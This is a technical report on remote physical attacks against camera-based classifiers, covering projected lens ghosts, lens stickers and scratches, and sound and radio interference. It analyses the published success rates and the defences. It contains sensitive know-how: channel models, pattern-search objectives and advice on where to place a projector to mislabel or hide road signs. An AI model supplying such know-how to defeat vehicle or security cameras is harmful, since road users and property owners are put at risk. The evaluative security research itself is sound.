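# Attacks on camera-based image classifiers through light, sound and electromagnetic interference, and how they are evaluated

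## How a camera-based classifier works and where its input can be altered

A camera-based classifier takes an image from a camera and assigns labels to what it shows, such as "stop sign", "pedestrian" or "intruder". Self-driving cars, drones and home surveillance systems act on these labels, for example by braking or sounding an alarm. The image is produced by a chain of physical parts that respond to more than the light of the scene, so someone with a projector, a loudspeaker or a radio transmitter can change the label even while the software runs correctly. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) observe in *GhostImage*, a study of light projected into camera lenses, that such attacks bypass digital defences like authentication and access control because the data are already false at their source.

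The *sensing channel* is everything between the scene and the digital image: the light path, the lens, the sensor, the motion sensors, the signal wiring and the processing inside the camera. A *remote attack* alters the camera's output from a distance, without touching the camera or its software.

### From the scene to the label

When a camera in an approaching car photographs a stop sign, daylight reflected off the sign enters the lens, which focuses it onto the image sensor. A small part of the incoming light bounces between the lens's glass elements before it reaches the sensor, where it leaves faint polygon-shaped patches called ghosts. These usually appear some distance from the image of the light source that caused them. Ghosts are normally too weak to notice, but a strong lamp or a projector makes them visible.

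The image sensor turns light into electric charge at each pixel. Each pixel has a maximum reading, and a laser can push a whole region of pixels to that maximum. Many sensors expose the image row by row, so a rapidly flickering lamp leaves stripes in it. Many also respond to infrared light, which people cannot see.

Automatic exposure keeps the picture from coming out too bright or too dark. The camera measures the overall brightness and changes the exposure time, the width of the aperture or both. Man and colleagues measured what this does under attack, with a projector pointed at a camera and a sheet of white paper in view. As the projector grew brighter, the paper grew darker in the image. They described the change with a dimming ratio,

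γ = I_env / (I + I_env),

where I is the illuminance (the light falling on a given area) that reaches the camera from the projector, and I_env is that of the surroundings. If the two are equal, γ is one half and the paper appears half as bright as before. The brightness of the ghost goes with γ · I, which keeps growing as I grows, though more and more slowly. Extra light thus brightens the attacker's pattern and darkens the real sign at the same time.

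Many cameras also use accelerometers and gyroscopes to correct for shake. Sound at the right frequency makes these sensors register movement that didn't happen, and the correction then blurs an otherwise steady picture. *Poltergeist*, by Ji, Cheng and colleagues, describes this attack.

The sensor sends its readings over wires, and any wire also acts as an antenna. According to *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, a wire picks up radio waves best when its length is close to a quarter of their wavelength. Radio-frequency interference can therefore corrupt the image signal even when the light reaching the sensor is unaltered.

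Xiao and colleagues call a disturbance *out-of-range* if it is the kind of signal the sensor is designed to measure but is too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as a blinding laser. They call it *cross-field* if it is a different kind of signal, such as sound that moves a gyroscope or radio waves that enter a cable. Manufacturers' tests largely overlook both because they concentrate on accuracy within the design range. Ordinary light projected onto a road sign fits neither term, because the camera records it as its designers intended.

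The camera then turns the raw readings into a normal picture by adjusting colour and brightness. An attacker reaches this stage indirectly, through light or interference that entered earlier, but the processing affects how the injected pattern appears in the picture. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack tuned to one camera's image processing, which fooled the classifier behind that camera but not classifiers behind other cameras.

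The finished image goes to an object detector, a neural network that returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Some systems crop the image to each box and pass the crop to a separate classifier, which computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An altered image can cause a wrong label at either stage, so the sound or radio waves used in an attack don't have to reach the detector or classifier themselves.

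### Adversarial examples and the limits of a physical attacker

Write x for the image and C(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. An *adversarial example* is an image x + Δ, where Δ is a change that an attacker has chosen so that

C(x + Δ) = t

for some wrong label t. Finding such a Δ is fairly mechanical for someone who has a copy of the network. The scores vary continuously with the pixels, so the attacker can calculate for every pixel whether a slight increase would raise the score of t relative to the rest, nudge all the pixels accordingly, and repeat. Many tiny nudges add up, and the label can flip although a person sees no difference. Most research on the subject, as Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) note in *Adversarial camera stickers*, has written Δ directly into the image file.

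An attacker outside the camera does not have this freedom. A projector can only add light to the scene, so Δ must be zero or positive before automatic exposure acts on the picture. The attacker also cannot produce fine detail. With ghosts, the number of projector pixels that fit into the patch falls with the square of the distance, and from far enough away only a few coarse blocks of colour remain. The attacker does not see the camera's picture and has to predict where the pattern will appear in it, which depends on the relative positions of projector, camera and sign. Because the dimming ratio includes the ambient light, I_env, a pattern that works in a dim room may be far too faint in the sun.

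Man and colleagues also found that the recorded pixel values vary randomly around the intended ones, so they searched for patterns that succeed on average over many random draws of this variation. That search requires a *channel model*, a formula fitted to measurements for predicting what the camera will record from what the attacker emits.

A physical attacker has less need to hide Δ from people. Digital attacks usually keep Δ below a small bound so that people do not notice it. Man and colleagues set no such bound, reasoning that people rarely look at the images inside an automated system. They kept Δ small mainly to save projector power.

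### What attackers want and what they know

A *creation attack* makes the system report an object that is not there, for example a stop sign on an empty road. An *alteration attack* makes it give a real object the wrong label, and a *hiding attack* makes it fail to report a real object. Creation and alteration attacks can be *targeted*, if the attacker needs one chosen label, or *untargeted*, if any wrong label will do. The names vary between papers. Ji and colleagues abbreviate "altering attack" as AA, but Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, uses AA for "appearing attack", which is a creation attack.

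In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, while in a *black-box* attack the attacker can at most observe its outputs. Khan and colleagues add a *grey-box* category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

These terms can be ambiguous because a system has a camera as well as a model, and an attacker may know more about one than the other. The weaker attacker in *GhostImage* owns a camera of the same type as the target and knows nothing about the classifier. The stronger one also has the classifier's parameters but still treats the inside of the camera as unknown. Ji and colleagues call their sound attack black-box because the attacker sees only the detector's labels and confidence scores. Xiao and colleagues class sound attacks on motion sensors as white-box because the attacker must know the sensor's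 resonant frequency. Both labels are correct, but the first refers to the detector and the second to the sensor, so "black-box" is clear only when the reader knows which part it describes.

### Attacks on the object, on the camera and from a distance

Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to touch. Printed patches and stickers go on the object. Li and colleagues recount an early demonstration in which stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Other researchers then found that standard object detectors of the time still recognised the sign. Researchers have since tried printed patches on production cars as well. Xiao and colleagues leave such physical adversarial examples out of their review of sensor attacks because the camera still works correctly and accurately records the altered object.

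Other attacks require access to the camera. Li and colleagues printed small coloured dots on transparent film and fixed the film over a lens. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus, so the camera records a soft translucent blot. They modelled each blot as a blend,

recorded pixel = (1 − α) · x + α · c,

where c is the colour of the dot and α its opacity, which is greatest at the centre and fades outwards. Unlike projected light, a dot can darken the picture as well as tint it. It cannot carry detail, however. Below a certain size, a smaller printed dot gave a blot of the same width that was merely fainter. With so few choices left, the search was simple. For one dot at a time, a program tried every position on a 45 by 45 grid in each of ten printable colours, kept the best combination and went on to the next dot, cycling through the dots until the result stopped improving. The finished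 pattern then had to work from every angle and distance, since the sticker stays the same while the view changes. Variants include a sheet of coloured film between lens and object and, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), lens stickers with a pattern of raindrops.

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, replaced the sticker with scratches that look like ordinary wear. In their attack, SLASH, an attacker briefly alone with a parked car scratches the camera lens or its protective cover. A scratch has almost no effect on the image in ordinary light, but it scatters light from a compact bright source, such as a headlight, into a streak across the image. If the headlight belongs to the car ahead, the streak follows that car from frame to frame. The attacker chooses the angle and offset of each of two scratches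 by computer search over recorded driving scenes.

SLASH aims to change a vehicle's estimated distance rather than its label. In software tests on night scenes, one depth-estimation model placed vehicles up to 32% too near and another up to 36% too far, while random scratches shifted the average estimate by less than 8%. In tests with a real scratched cover and an approaching car, the largest daytime error made the car appear about 26 metres away when it was about 20 metres away. In a night-time control test with the same cover but the car's lights off, the average shift was only 0.1% for one model and −1.6% for another, so the error comes from the scratch and the bright light together.

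The effect on object detectors was weaker. Their distance estimates changed by less than 9% in the software tests, but in daytime scenes the detectors missed 5 to 8% of the vehicles they had found before the attack, which amounts to a hiding attack. He and colleagues also trained a depth model on attacked images as a defence, but a new scratch optimised against the retrained model got past it. An attack designed to get past a known defence is called an *adaptive attack*.

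The rest of this report mainly covers remote attacks, which require no contact with the object or the camera. They leave no sticker or scratch for an inspector to find. However, the attacker's equipment must be in place, switched on and aimed at the right moment, whereas a scratch keeps working after the attacker has gone.

Man and colleagues point out that earlier remote attacks on cameras mostly blinded them. A laser can do this by saturating the sensor from more than ten metres away with cheap hand-held equipment, although keeping the beam on a distant lens often takes a fixed mount. Xiao and colleagues add that the attack requires no special knowledge of the sensor. But software that checks for tampering can easily detect the loss of the picture, and a vehicle with radar or other sensors can fall back on them. Newer attacks leave a usable picture with false content, so a check that looks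 only for a lost picture does not detect them.

### What counts as a success

The *attack success rate* is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. The figure means little unless we know what the attacker was trying to achieve and whether an attempt is an image, a frame of video or a whole drive past a sign. In the lens sticker experiments, Li and colleagues filmed objects through stickered lenses for five pairs of object and target label. They ran 1,000 frames of each film through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. With the sticker meant to make a keyboard be classified as a computer mouse, the network labelled 548 frames "mouse", 271 correctly and 181 as something else. The success rate is therefore 54.8% for a targeted attack, where only "mouse" counts, and 72.9% for an untargeted one, where any wrong label counts. The averages over the five pairs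 are just over 52% and 73%.

The untargeted figure overstates the attack's effect, because the classifier also makes mistakes without the attack. On ordinary test photographs with no sticker, the same network mislabelled 15% of keyboards and 36% of street signs. Li and colleagues do not report how many frames of their videos it mislabelled with a clean lens. The targeted figure is stronger evidence, because 0% of test photographs received the target label without the attack. However, the thousand frames show the same keyboard, so they cannot be counted as independent trials.

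A wrong label in a frame may also have no further effect. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the whole vehicle. The error changes the vehicle's behavior only if it persists through comparison with other sensors, tracking over time and route planning. An attack achieves *system-level success* when it changes what the complete product reports or does.

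Finally, results differ in where their images come from. An *emulated result* uses images that researchers altered in software, following a model of the attack, while a *captured result* uses images that a real camera recorded under attack. Ji and colleagues began with emulation. They blurred road photographs in an image editor and gave them to YOLO V3, a common object detector. It detected a car with a confidence of 0.997 in the clear picture and 0.919 after slight blur, and detected nothing after medium blur. This test is good evidence that blur can hide a car from the detector, but no evidence that a loudspeaker can produce the blur. Khan and colleagues report that most of the studies they reviewed tested their attacks on existing datasets or in simulation, and only some went on to physical tests.

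Success rates on captured images need not be lower than on emulated ones. When Li and colleagues added the six dots of their keyboard sticker in software, the attack produced its target label in 36% of test photographs. When they filmed a keyboard with the real sticker, the rate was 54.8%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the photographs show many different keyboards and the film shows only one. The 49.6% in their paper's abstract matches an emulated result with ten dots, whereas the real stickers had six.

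Attacks that project light into a lens succeed much less often when a camera records the pattern than when it is added to the image in software. Man and colleagues tested creation attacks at a distance of one metre, by an attacker with no knowledge of the classifier. The attacks succeeded with 98% of images when the pattern was added in software and 41% when a camera recorded it. They attribute the loss to distortion in the projector and the camera.

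## Light projected into the lens: the GhostImage experiments

If an attacker aims a projector at a camera's lens to add a false sign to the picture, the projector's light appears where the projector stands, because the lens focuses light from each point of the scene onto one point of the picture. To lay a pattern over a real stop sign this way, the attacker would have to put the projector between the camera and the sign, where it would hide the sign.

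Man and colleagues proved that adding a lens in front of the camera cannot make the projector's image overlap the sign's. Suppose the projector stands just above the sign, at the same distance d₁ from the added lens. The lens forms an image of both at distance d₃, magnifying the sign and the gap between sign and projector by the same factor, d₃/d₁. The camera's own lens then magnifies the gap again. Neither factor can be zero, so a gap always remains.

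A slanted sheet of glass combines the sign and the projector's pattern in one image, because it lets light from the sign through and reflects the pattern into the camera. In the laboratory, Man and colleagues used an ordinary pane and patterns of 4 by 4 coloured blocks, and got the classifier to output the wrong label they had chosen in 55% of attempts. But someone has to set up the pane in front of the camera, so the attack loses much of the advantage of working from a distance.

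### Where the ghost appears

GhostImage avoids the problem by using lens ghosts. Because a ghost appears away from the image of its light source, the projector can stand to one side while one of its ghosts overlaps the sign in the camera's image. Everyday ghosts have a single colour because most lamps are single points of light. Man and colleagues found that a projector's ghost can contain a picture because beams from many projector pixels enter the same ghost.

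The attacker has to calculate where the ghost will fall. A *camera matrix*, a table of 3 by 4 numbers measured on a camera of the same type, converts the projector's position in space into the position A of its image in the picture. To get from A to the ghost G, Man and colleagues moved a flashlight around in front of the camera and recorded both positions. The centre of the picture, O, lay on the line through A and G, and for each ghost the ratio of the distances AO and OG had a fixed value r. Hence

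G = O − (A − O)/r.

For the largest ghost in their main camera, r was about 0.4, so a flashlight that appears 100 pixels left of the centre produces a ghost 250 pixels right of the centre. Other ghosts have other values of r, and where r is negative the ghost lies on the same side of the centre as the flashlight. To place a ghost over a sign, an attacker sets G to the sign's position in the image, solves for A, and finds a spot from which the projector appears at A. Man and colleagues suggest a bridge over the road, a traffic island, the car in front or a drone.

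A ratio of 0.4 creates two problems for the attacker. The projector's image is nearer to the centre than the ghost, so whenever the ghost is in the picture, the projector is too, surrounded by a burst of light. Man and colleagues reply that the light source can stay outside the camera's view, which is possible only for a ghost whose r is above 1 or below −1. A ratio of 0.4 also magnifies errors. If the projector's image is one pixel from its expected position, the ghost is off by 2.5 pixels.

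### How much detail the ghost can carry

Only a small part of the projected picture enters the ghost, and that part shrinks with distance. The number of projector pixels in the ghost is

P_f = P_O · S_f / [(h/w) · (d/r_throw)²].

P_O is the number of pixels in the whole projected picture, and S_f is the area of the part that ends up in the ghost, which is constant for a given camera. The picture has width w and height h when it reaches the camera at distance d. The *throw ratio*, r_throw, is d divided by w, so a high throw ratio means a narrow beam. The denominator is the area of the projected picture at the camera. At twice the distance, the picture covers four times the area, so the ghost receives a quarter of the pixels, or half as many per side. The number of pixels per side therefore falls as 1/d.

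Man and colleagues replaced the projector's lens with a cheap camera zoom lens, which raised the throw ratio from at most 7.2 to 20. According to the paper, this increased the pattern at one metre from 9 by 9 pixels to 32 by 32. Their published parameters give 9 pixels per side for the original lens, but only about 26 for the new one.

Starting from 32 pixels per side at one metre, the law gives about 32, 16, 11, 8 and 6 at one to five metres. Man and colleagues tested patterns of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, halving the number with every metre, yet attribute these values to the law. At five metres they used four blocks of colour where the law allows about forty. Part of the decline in success with distance thus comes from using coarser patterns than the projector could have delivered. However, the law doesn't account for blur, and the captured ghosts were visibly blurred, so finer patterns might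 not have survived at five metres either.

### A formula for what the camera will record

The pattern also changes in colour and brightness on its way into the picture. Man and colleagues describe these changes with a channel model for each pixel:

y = γ(I) · (ρ · I · H · δ/‖δ‖ + x).

Here x is the colour the pixel would have without the attack, δ is the colour the attacker sends to the projector, and y is the colour the camera records. Each has a red, a green and a blue value.

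The term δ/‖δ‖ keeps the hue of the projected colour and removes its brightness. Brightness enters separately through I, the illuminance from the projector at the camera. Man and colleagues measured how I depends on the projector by varying the pixel values and lamp power and reading a light meter in front of the camera. The readings followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at the projector's maximum. In the model, I also falls with the square of the distance.

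H is a 3 by 3 matrix that corrects the colour. The researchers fitted it by least squares to 100 random colours projected against a dark background. A perfect projector and camera would leave every colour unchanged. The fitted matrix halves red and green, keeps 80% of blue and adds a tenth of the blue value to the red. Projected white, with all three values at 1, becomes 0.6 red, 0.5 green and 0.8 blue, so ghosts look bluish.

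The constant ρ sets how bright a ghost the camera produces from a given amount of light. The ghost is added to x, because light from two sources adds up.

Finally, γ is the dimming ratio of automatic exposure, I_env/(I + I_env). Man and colleagues list indoor values of 300 lux from the surroundings and 400 lux from the projector, which give a γ of 0.43, so the real sign loses more than half its brightness. Because γ multiplies the whole bracket, exposure control dims the ghost by the same factor and leaves the ratio between ghost and sign unchanged. This dimming still helps the attacker, who can raise I without saturating the pixels and turning the pattern white.

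In the formula, brighter surroundings move γ towards 1 and so make the ghost brighter. In a real camera, the same ghost comes out fainter in daylight because the exposure is already short. The formula can therefore hold in all conditions only if ρ shrinks as the surroundings brighten. Man and colleagues treat ρ as a constant and suggest that an attacker can enter the current value of I_env. Outdoors, this would lead the attacker to expect a brighter ghost than the camera would record.

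As a check, the paper shows one pattern as projected, as predicted and as captured. Apart from the blur, the prediction is much closer to the captured ghost than the projected pattern is.

### Searching for a pattern

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can only shrink a photograph of the desired sign to the available number of pixels and project it. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate a better pattern. Man and colleagues set this up as a search for the pattern Δ that minimises

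E[R(Δ)] + c · L, with L = max{−κ, max_{i≠t} E[Z_i(y)] − E[Z_t(y)]}.

Z_i(y) is the classifier's raw score for class i on the picture y, and t is the label the attacker wants. L compares the expected score of t with that of the highest-scoring other class. It is positive when the other class scores higher and negative when t does. Raising t's score more than κ above the other class's brings no further benefit, so κ sets how confident the wrong label should be. R(Δ) is a penalty on the projected light, and the constant c sets how much weight success has relative to that penalty.

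E is the average over many random draws of the variation in the recorded pixel values. The program gets y from the channel model, so it selects patterns that still work after the dimming and the blue tint.

The number of values the attacker can set depends on the ghost's resolution and whether it is in colour. A ghost of one grey level has only one value, which Man and colleagues consider insufficient for a targeted attack. A ghost of one colour has three values, a 2 by 2 grid of colours has 12, and a 32 by 32 grid has 3,072.

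Without a further rule, the search would also darken some pixels, which a projector cannot do. The preprint therefore uses a lopsided cost,

R(Δ) = e^(−α(Δ−ω)) + e^(β(Δ−ω)),

with α = 8 and β = 2, where ω is a shift meant to place the lowest cost at zero light. As printed, the lowest cost lies at 2ω, apparently because of a wrong sign. With the sign corrected, and the cost measured from its lowest point, removing half a unit of light costs nearly nine times as much as adding half a unit. In the conference version Man and colleagues replaced this penalty with the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which turns any number into a positive one and so rules out negative light altogether.

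### Indoor results without knowledge of the classifier

The main experiments used eight classes of American road sign from LISA, a collection of traffic sign photographs, with about 80 photographs per class. Man and colleagues trained a small neural network on four fifths of them, and it labelled 96% of the rest correctly. For alteration attacks, they put up a printed sign and projected a shrunken photograph of a different sign into the camera. They then cropped the ghost out of the captured picture and gave the crop to the network. An attempt succeeded if the network returned the label of the projected sign. For creation attacks, they replaced the printed sign with a blackboard.

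The table gives the success rates for an attacker who does not know the classifier.

| Distance | Pixels per side by the 1/d law | Pixels per side tested | Creation, in software | Creation, captured | Alteration, in software | Alteration, captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 | 32 | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16 | 16 | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 11 | 8 | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
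| 4 m | 8 | 4 | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 6 | 2 | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

Between one and three metres, the success rates on captured images hardly change, although the pattern shrinks from 32 pixels per side to 8. The main obstacle at these distances is the distortion that the projector and camera add to the pattern. At four and five metres, the attack also does badly in software, because a pattern with so few blocks no longer looks like any particular sign. Man and colleagues attribute the generally lower success rates for alteration to the real sign, which remains visible behind the ghost and makes the classifier more likely to choose the correct label.

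If a classifier gave every ghost the same label, a creation attack would score 12.5% whatever the attacker projected, because that label would match one target in eight. The success rates on captured images were 10% at five metres, below that baseline, and 15% at four metres, barely above it, so neither is evidence that the attack works at those distances.

It is also unclear what the denominator of the alteration rates is. In the preprint's evaluation algorithm, k photographs are projected for each pair of one of m printed sign classes and one of m target classes, skipping pairs of identical classes. That makes km(m − 1) attempts, but the last line divides the successes by km². With eight classes, an attack that never failed would score only 87.5%. Two of the rates that Man and colleagues report for alteration in software, 95% and 88%, exceed this maximum, so they must have a different denominator.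 The conference version describes the procedure in words without giving a divisor. If the captured rates came from the preprint's algorithm, the 33% at one metre should be about 38%, a small correction in the attack's favour, but a reader cannot tell whether it is needed.

### What knowledge of the classifier adds

Creation attacks with a calculated pattern succeeded every time at all five resolutions when emulated with the channel model, even with only four blocks of colour. Calculating the pattern took 10 to 30 seconds per image on one graphics processor. Captured creation attacks also reached 100% at one metre, compared with 41% for the shrunken photographs, and Man and colleagues report that the success rate fell only slightly with distance.

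Alteration attacks remained harder, especially from three metres, because the real sign was still visible and the ghost did not line up with it perfectly. Man and colleagues show the captured rates in a graph, but the indoor rate at four metres can be estimated from their remark that the outdoor rates at that distance, 51% and 42.9%, were 30% lower. It was somewhere between 60% and 80%, depending on whether they mean 30 percentage points or 30 per cent. Without knowledge of the classifier, the indoor rate was 10%.

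Man and colleagues report an overall success rate of 75% for emulated alteration with 8 by 8 patterns, but the rate varied widely between pairs of signs. Of the 56 possible changes from one sign to another, 40 always worked, 14 never did, and the other two worked in 90% and 97.2% of attempts. (The 75% is the mean over these 56 pairs, so the denominator was the number of pairs attempted.) The stop sign could be turned into every other sign except the school sign, which was the hardest target overall. Man and colleagues attribute this to the school sign's green colour and unusual outline. An attacker with the classifier's parameters can find out in advance which changes work, so the average is a poor guide to that attacker's chances of success.

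At high resolution, the patterns resemble the target signs, with two vertical bars for "added lane" and a circle for "stop ahead", all in blue because the channel model favours blue. Searches from different random starting points arrived at similar patterns. For road signs, the search seems partly to reproduce the target sign in a form that survives passing through the lens.

When Man and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, they obtained patterns that look random. They attribute this to photographs of cats differing from one another far more than photographs of stop signs do, which leaves the classifier less confident about each class and easier to mislead. The attack succeeded more often on the ten-class CIFAR-10 network than on road signs, even though that network was trained with distillation, a method intended to resist adversarial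 examples. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, targeted attacks succeeded almost always with at least 15 by 15 blocks and much less often with 10 by 10 or fewer. Untargeted alteration needed far fewer blocks. A single colour caused a wrong label in 50% of cases, 2 by 2 blocks in 80%, and 3 by 3 or more in all of them.

These results come only from emulated attacks. Man and colleagues justify this by pointing out that emulated and captured attacks had similar success rates in the road sign tests. The rates were similar for calculated creation patterns tested indoors with the camera they had used to fit the channel model. Their success rates in other settings were lower.

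### Outdoors

For the outdoor test, Man and colleagues mounted the camera on the hood of a car at an intersection with a stop sign and put the projector on the kerb about four metres away. They used calculated patterns and the channel model from the laboratory without refitting it. The attack failed every time at noon. It succeeded in 51% of attempts at dusk and 42.9% at night with the car's headlights on. At both dusk and night, it always succeeded in making the classifier label the stop sign as "yield", "added lane" or "pedestrian crossing" when one of these was the target.

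The night figure equals three sevenths. If the stop sign was the only sign in the test, there were seven possible wrong labels, and the figure is consistent with the attack always working for three of them and never for the other four. Man and colleagues stress the three successes because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may not stop. The concern is reasonable, but the test measured the label, not how a car would behave.

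Noon was 10 times as bright as dusk and more than 1,000 times as bright as night, so the attack's failure at noon is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why the attack did slightly worse at night than at dusk. According to the laboratory parameters, the projector delivers at most 1,200 lux at one metre, or about 75 lux at four metres. Exposure control would respond to that much added light by dimming the scene by only 2% at dusk, when the ambient light was 4,000 lux, but by about 70% at night, when it was 30 lux. If this dimming were decisive, the attack should have done much better at night. The headlights may have lit up the sign, and the laboratory figures may not apply to the road. In either case, the outdoor test does not support the idea that the attack works because of exposure control.

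### Other cameras

Man and colleagues repeated the creation attacks on road signs with a second camera that had a simpler lens and a smaller aperture. At one metre, this camera allowed patterns of only 16 by 16 pixels. The success rates at one to four metres were 75%, 46.25%, 33.75% and 12.5%. The rate at four metres equals the one in eight that a constant label would produce, so the attack had no demonstrable effect at that distance.

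The researchers could not switch on this camera's automatic exposure, and they reasonably take the 75% success rate at one metre as a sign that the attack works without it. But the camera also had a different lens and a lower resolution, and the channel model came from the main camera, so the drop from 100% to 75% cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. The results also qualify the paper's claim that the model carries over to other cameras without refitting. Some attacks still succeed at short range, but they are considerably less reliable than on the main camera.

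The third camera was a Ring indoor home-security camera. Man and colleagues imagined an alarm that sounds when a classifier recognises an intruder, and an attacker who wants the classifier to give the intruder a harmless label. The classifier was Inception V3, a standard network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include "person", so the researchers used six photographs of things people wear, such as sunglasses, a sweatshirt and a sarong. They displayed the photographs on a monitor and prepared ten patterns of 3 by 3 blocks for each. Every attempt succeeded, and typical wrong labels were "geyser", "laptop" and "plastic bag".

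The result shows that nine blocks of colour can still mislead a large network after passing through the lens of a consumer camera. But this was the easiest version of the task, because the attack was untargeted, the distance was one metre and the scene was a still photograph. The 100% rate is also based on only six photographs. The camera supplied only the pictures, so the experiment did not test whether Ring's own software would have missed a person.

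Man, Li and Gerdes (2023) published an extended journal version of the work, *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*. They again report success rates of up to 100% with three cameras, depending on distance, including for targeted attacks. The paper adds a countermeasure that checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object.

### Aiming, sunlight and the object detector

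The ghost has to cover the image of the sign almost completely, which is difficult if the camera is moving. Man and colleagues concede that an attacker who cannot track the camera accurately will inject ghosts only occasionally. But they argue that others have already built systems that track cameras to blind them, and that a few false frames can be enough to cause a wrong action.

Comparing the attack with blinding makes it look easier than it is. To blind a camera, the beam only has to hit the lens, but to alter a sign it must also come from a position that puts the ghost on the sign. As a car approaches, the images of both the sign and the projector move across the picture. The beam is also narrow. With a throw ratio of 20, it is 5 centimetres wide at one metre and 20 centimetres at four. Man and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because people nearby do not notice the light.

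Man and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the projector should deliver about four thirds of the ambient illuminance for the attack to succeed every time, which in full sun means more than 50,000 lux. Illuminance grows with the square of the throw ratio and falls with the square of the distance, so the attacker can concentrate the light with a longer lens. They calculate that a typical projector with a throw ratio of 100 would be strong enough at one metre, but its beam would be only one centimetre wide, which makes aiming even harder. Brighter projectors would partly avoid this trade-off. The researchers also point out that dawn, dusk, night, clouds and shade together account for more than half of the day.

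The road sign tests also left out the object detector. In a car, a detector has to select the part of the picture containing the ghost before the classifier receives it, but in these tests the researchers cropped the ghost themselves. Man and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a detector will select it. They suggest designing patterns that both attract the detector and fool the classifier, and they cite earlier attacks on detectors. Their own evidence is a single example, a projected stop sign that the detector YOLOv3 found and labelled correctly. This shows that a ghost can pass through a detector, but how often this happens, and whether it happens with the coarse patterns used at longer distances, remains open.

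The high success rates also depend on having the classifier's parameters. Man and colleagues expect that an attacker could succeed without them, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, but they did not test this with ghosts. The only results from captured images without such knowledge are for shrunken photographs, whose success rates never exceeded 41%.

### Lens hoods

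The most direct defence is to keep stray light out with a lens hood, a short tube or collar around the front of the lens that blocks light from the side. Man and colleagues consider hoods unsuitable for many vehicles and surveillance cameras because they narrow the field of view. A hood short enough to preserve the full view would still block light from a projector outside that view, but not from one inside it. The projector must be inside the view to use the main camera's largest ghost.

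Anti-glare coatings weaken ghosts without removing them, and Man and colleagues know of no lens that is free of flare. They mention that liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape, produce fewer ghosts because they have only one internal reflection path, but few cameras used them at the time.

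## Images projected onto objects and surfaces

An attacker can also point the projector at the sign instead of the camera. The sign reflects the projected light along with the daylight, so the pattern covers the sign in the image from every camera facing it. The attacker doesn't have to track a moving lens or work out where a ghost will fall. A lens hood doesn't help, because it has to let in light from the sign. However, people can see the pattern, and the sign's colour limits what the projector can do.

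### How surface colour, ambient light and projection combine

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe the picture of a lit surface with a channel model for each pixel:

g = V · M(f) + b.

Here f is the colour the attacker sends to the projector, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and g is the colour the camera records. M is the projector's response curve, which converts each value into an amount of light. The offset b comes from the ambient light. V is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how strongly the surface at a given pixel reflects each projected colour into each of the camera's colour channels. V and b differ from pixel to pixel, but six photographs of the scene under different projected patterns are enough to fit the model.

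V multiplies the projected light, so the range of colours a projector can produce varies from spot to spot, whereas the formula for lens ghosts adds the ghost regardless of the colour beneath it. On a dark surface all the entries of V are small, so even full projector power changes the picture little. Red paint absorbs most green and blue light, so a projector can brighten it but hardly turn it blue. A glossy surface reflects much of the light like a mirror, either past the camera or into it as glare. Gnanasambandam and colleagues list a shiny apple and a bright red shirt as hard cases, the shirt because its red value is already close to the camera's maximum.

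A projector can only add light, so Gnanasambandam and colleagues first light the whole object in uniform grey, which most classifiers tolerate. The pattern can then be darker than the grey in some places and brighter in others.

Ambient light narrows the range further. If a surface receives A lux of ambient light and the projector can add P lux of white light, a white spot can become at most (A + P)/A times as bright as before. With 800 lux from the projector, this factor is 7.7 in a dim hall at 120 lux, 2.3 at 600 lux, and 1.04 on a sunny day at 18,000 lux.

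### SLAP: hiding a stop sign

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) used a projector for a hiding attack on a stop sign. The name stands for "short-lived adversarial perturbations". Unlike with a sticker, an attacker can switch the projected pattern on for one car and off for the next.

Their channel model is a small neural network, P, which takes a colour of the sign and a projected colour and returns the colour the camera should record. To train it, they filmed the sign while projecting 27 colours onto it. They left a pause without projection between colours because the camera took several frames to adjust to each one, and they took the median of ten frames to remove sensor noise. They then averaged the recorded colour over all pixels where the sign had the same original colour. The trained model was off by less than 1% per colour channel, but they measured this on the training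 data. As expected, the model showed that projection could turn the red parts of the sign only into shades of red, while the white parts could also turn blue.

The attacker then searches for the projected image w that minimises

E[J(f(t + m · P(x, w)))] + λ · ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w).

Here x is a picture of the sign, and P(x, w) is its predicted appearance under the projection. The program uses a random transformation m to place this picture into a road scene t, then gives the result to the network f. J is the network's score for "stop sign", summed over all boxes if f is an object detector. The second term keeps the sign close to its normal appearance, and λ sets the weight of this term. TV, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring cells of the pattern, because the camera would blur fine detail. Every step is differentiable, so the program can improve the pattern gradually,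 as in a digital attack.

E is an average over random scenes, which makes the pattern work as a car approaches the sign. The program varied the sign's size from 25 to 90 pixels, tilted it by up to 30 degrees in each direction, and changed its brightness and rotation. It also put the sign on a post, because the post helps detectors recognize the sign.

For the indoor test, Lovisotto and colleagues placed a projector two metres from a real stop sign in a lecture theatre. They filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side. They had measured the colours with a webcam but filmed the attack with a phone, so the attacker apparently doesn't need the same type of camera as the target.

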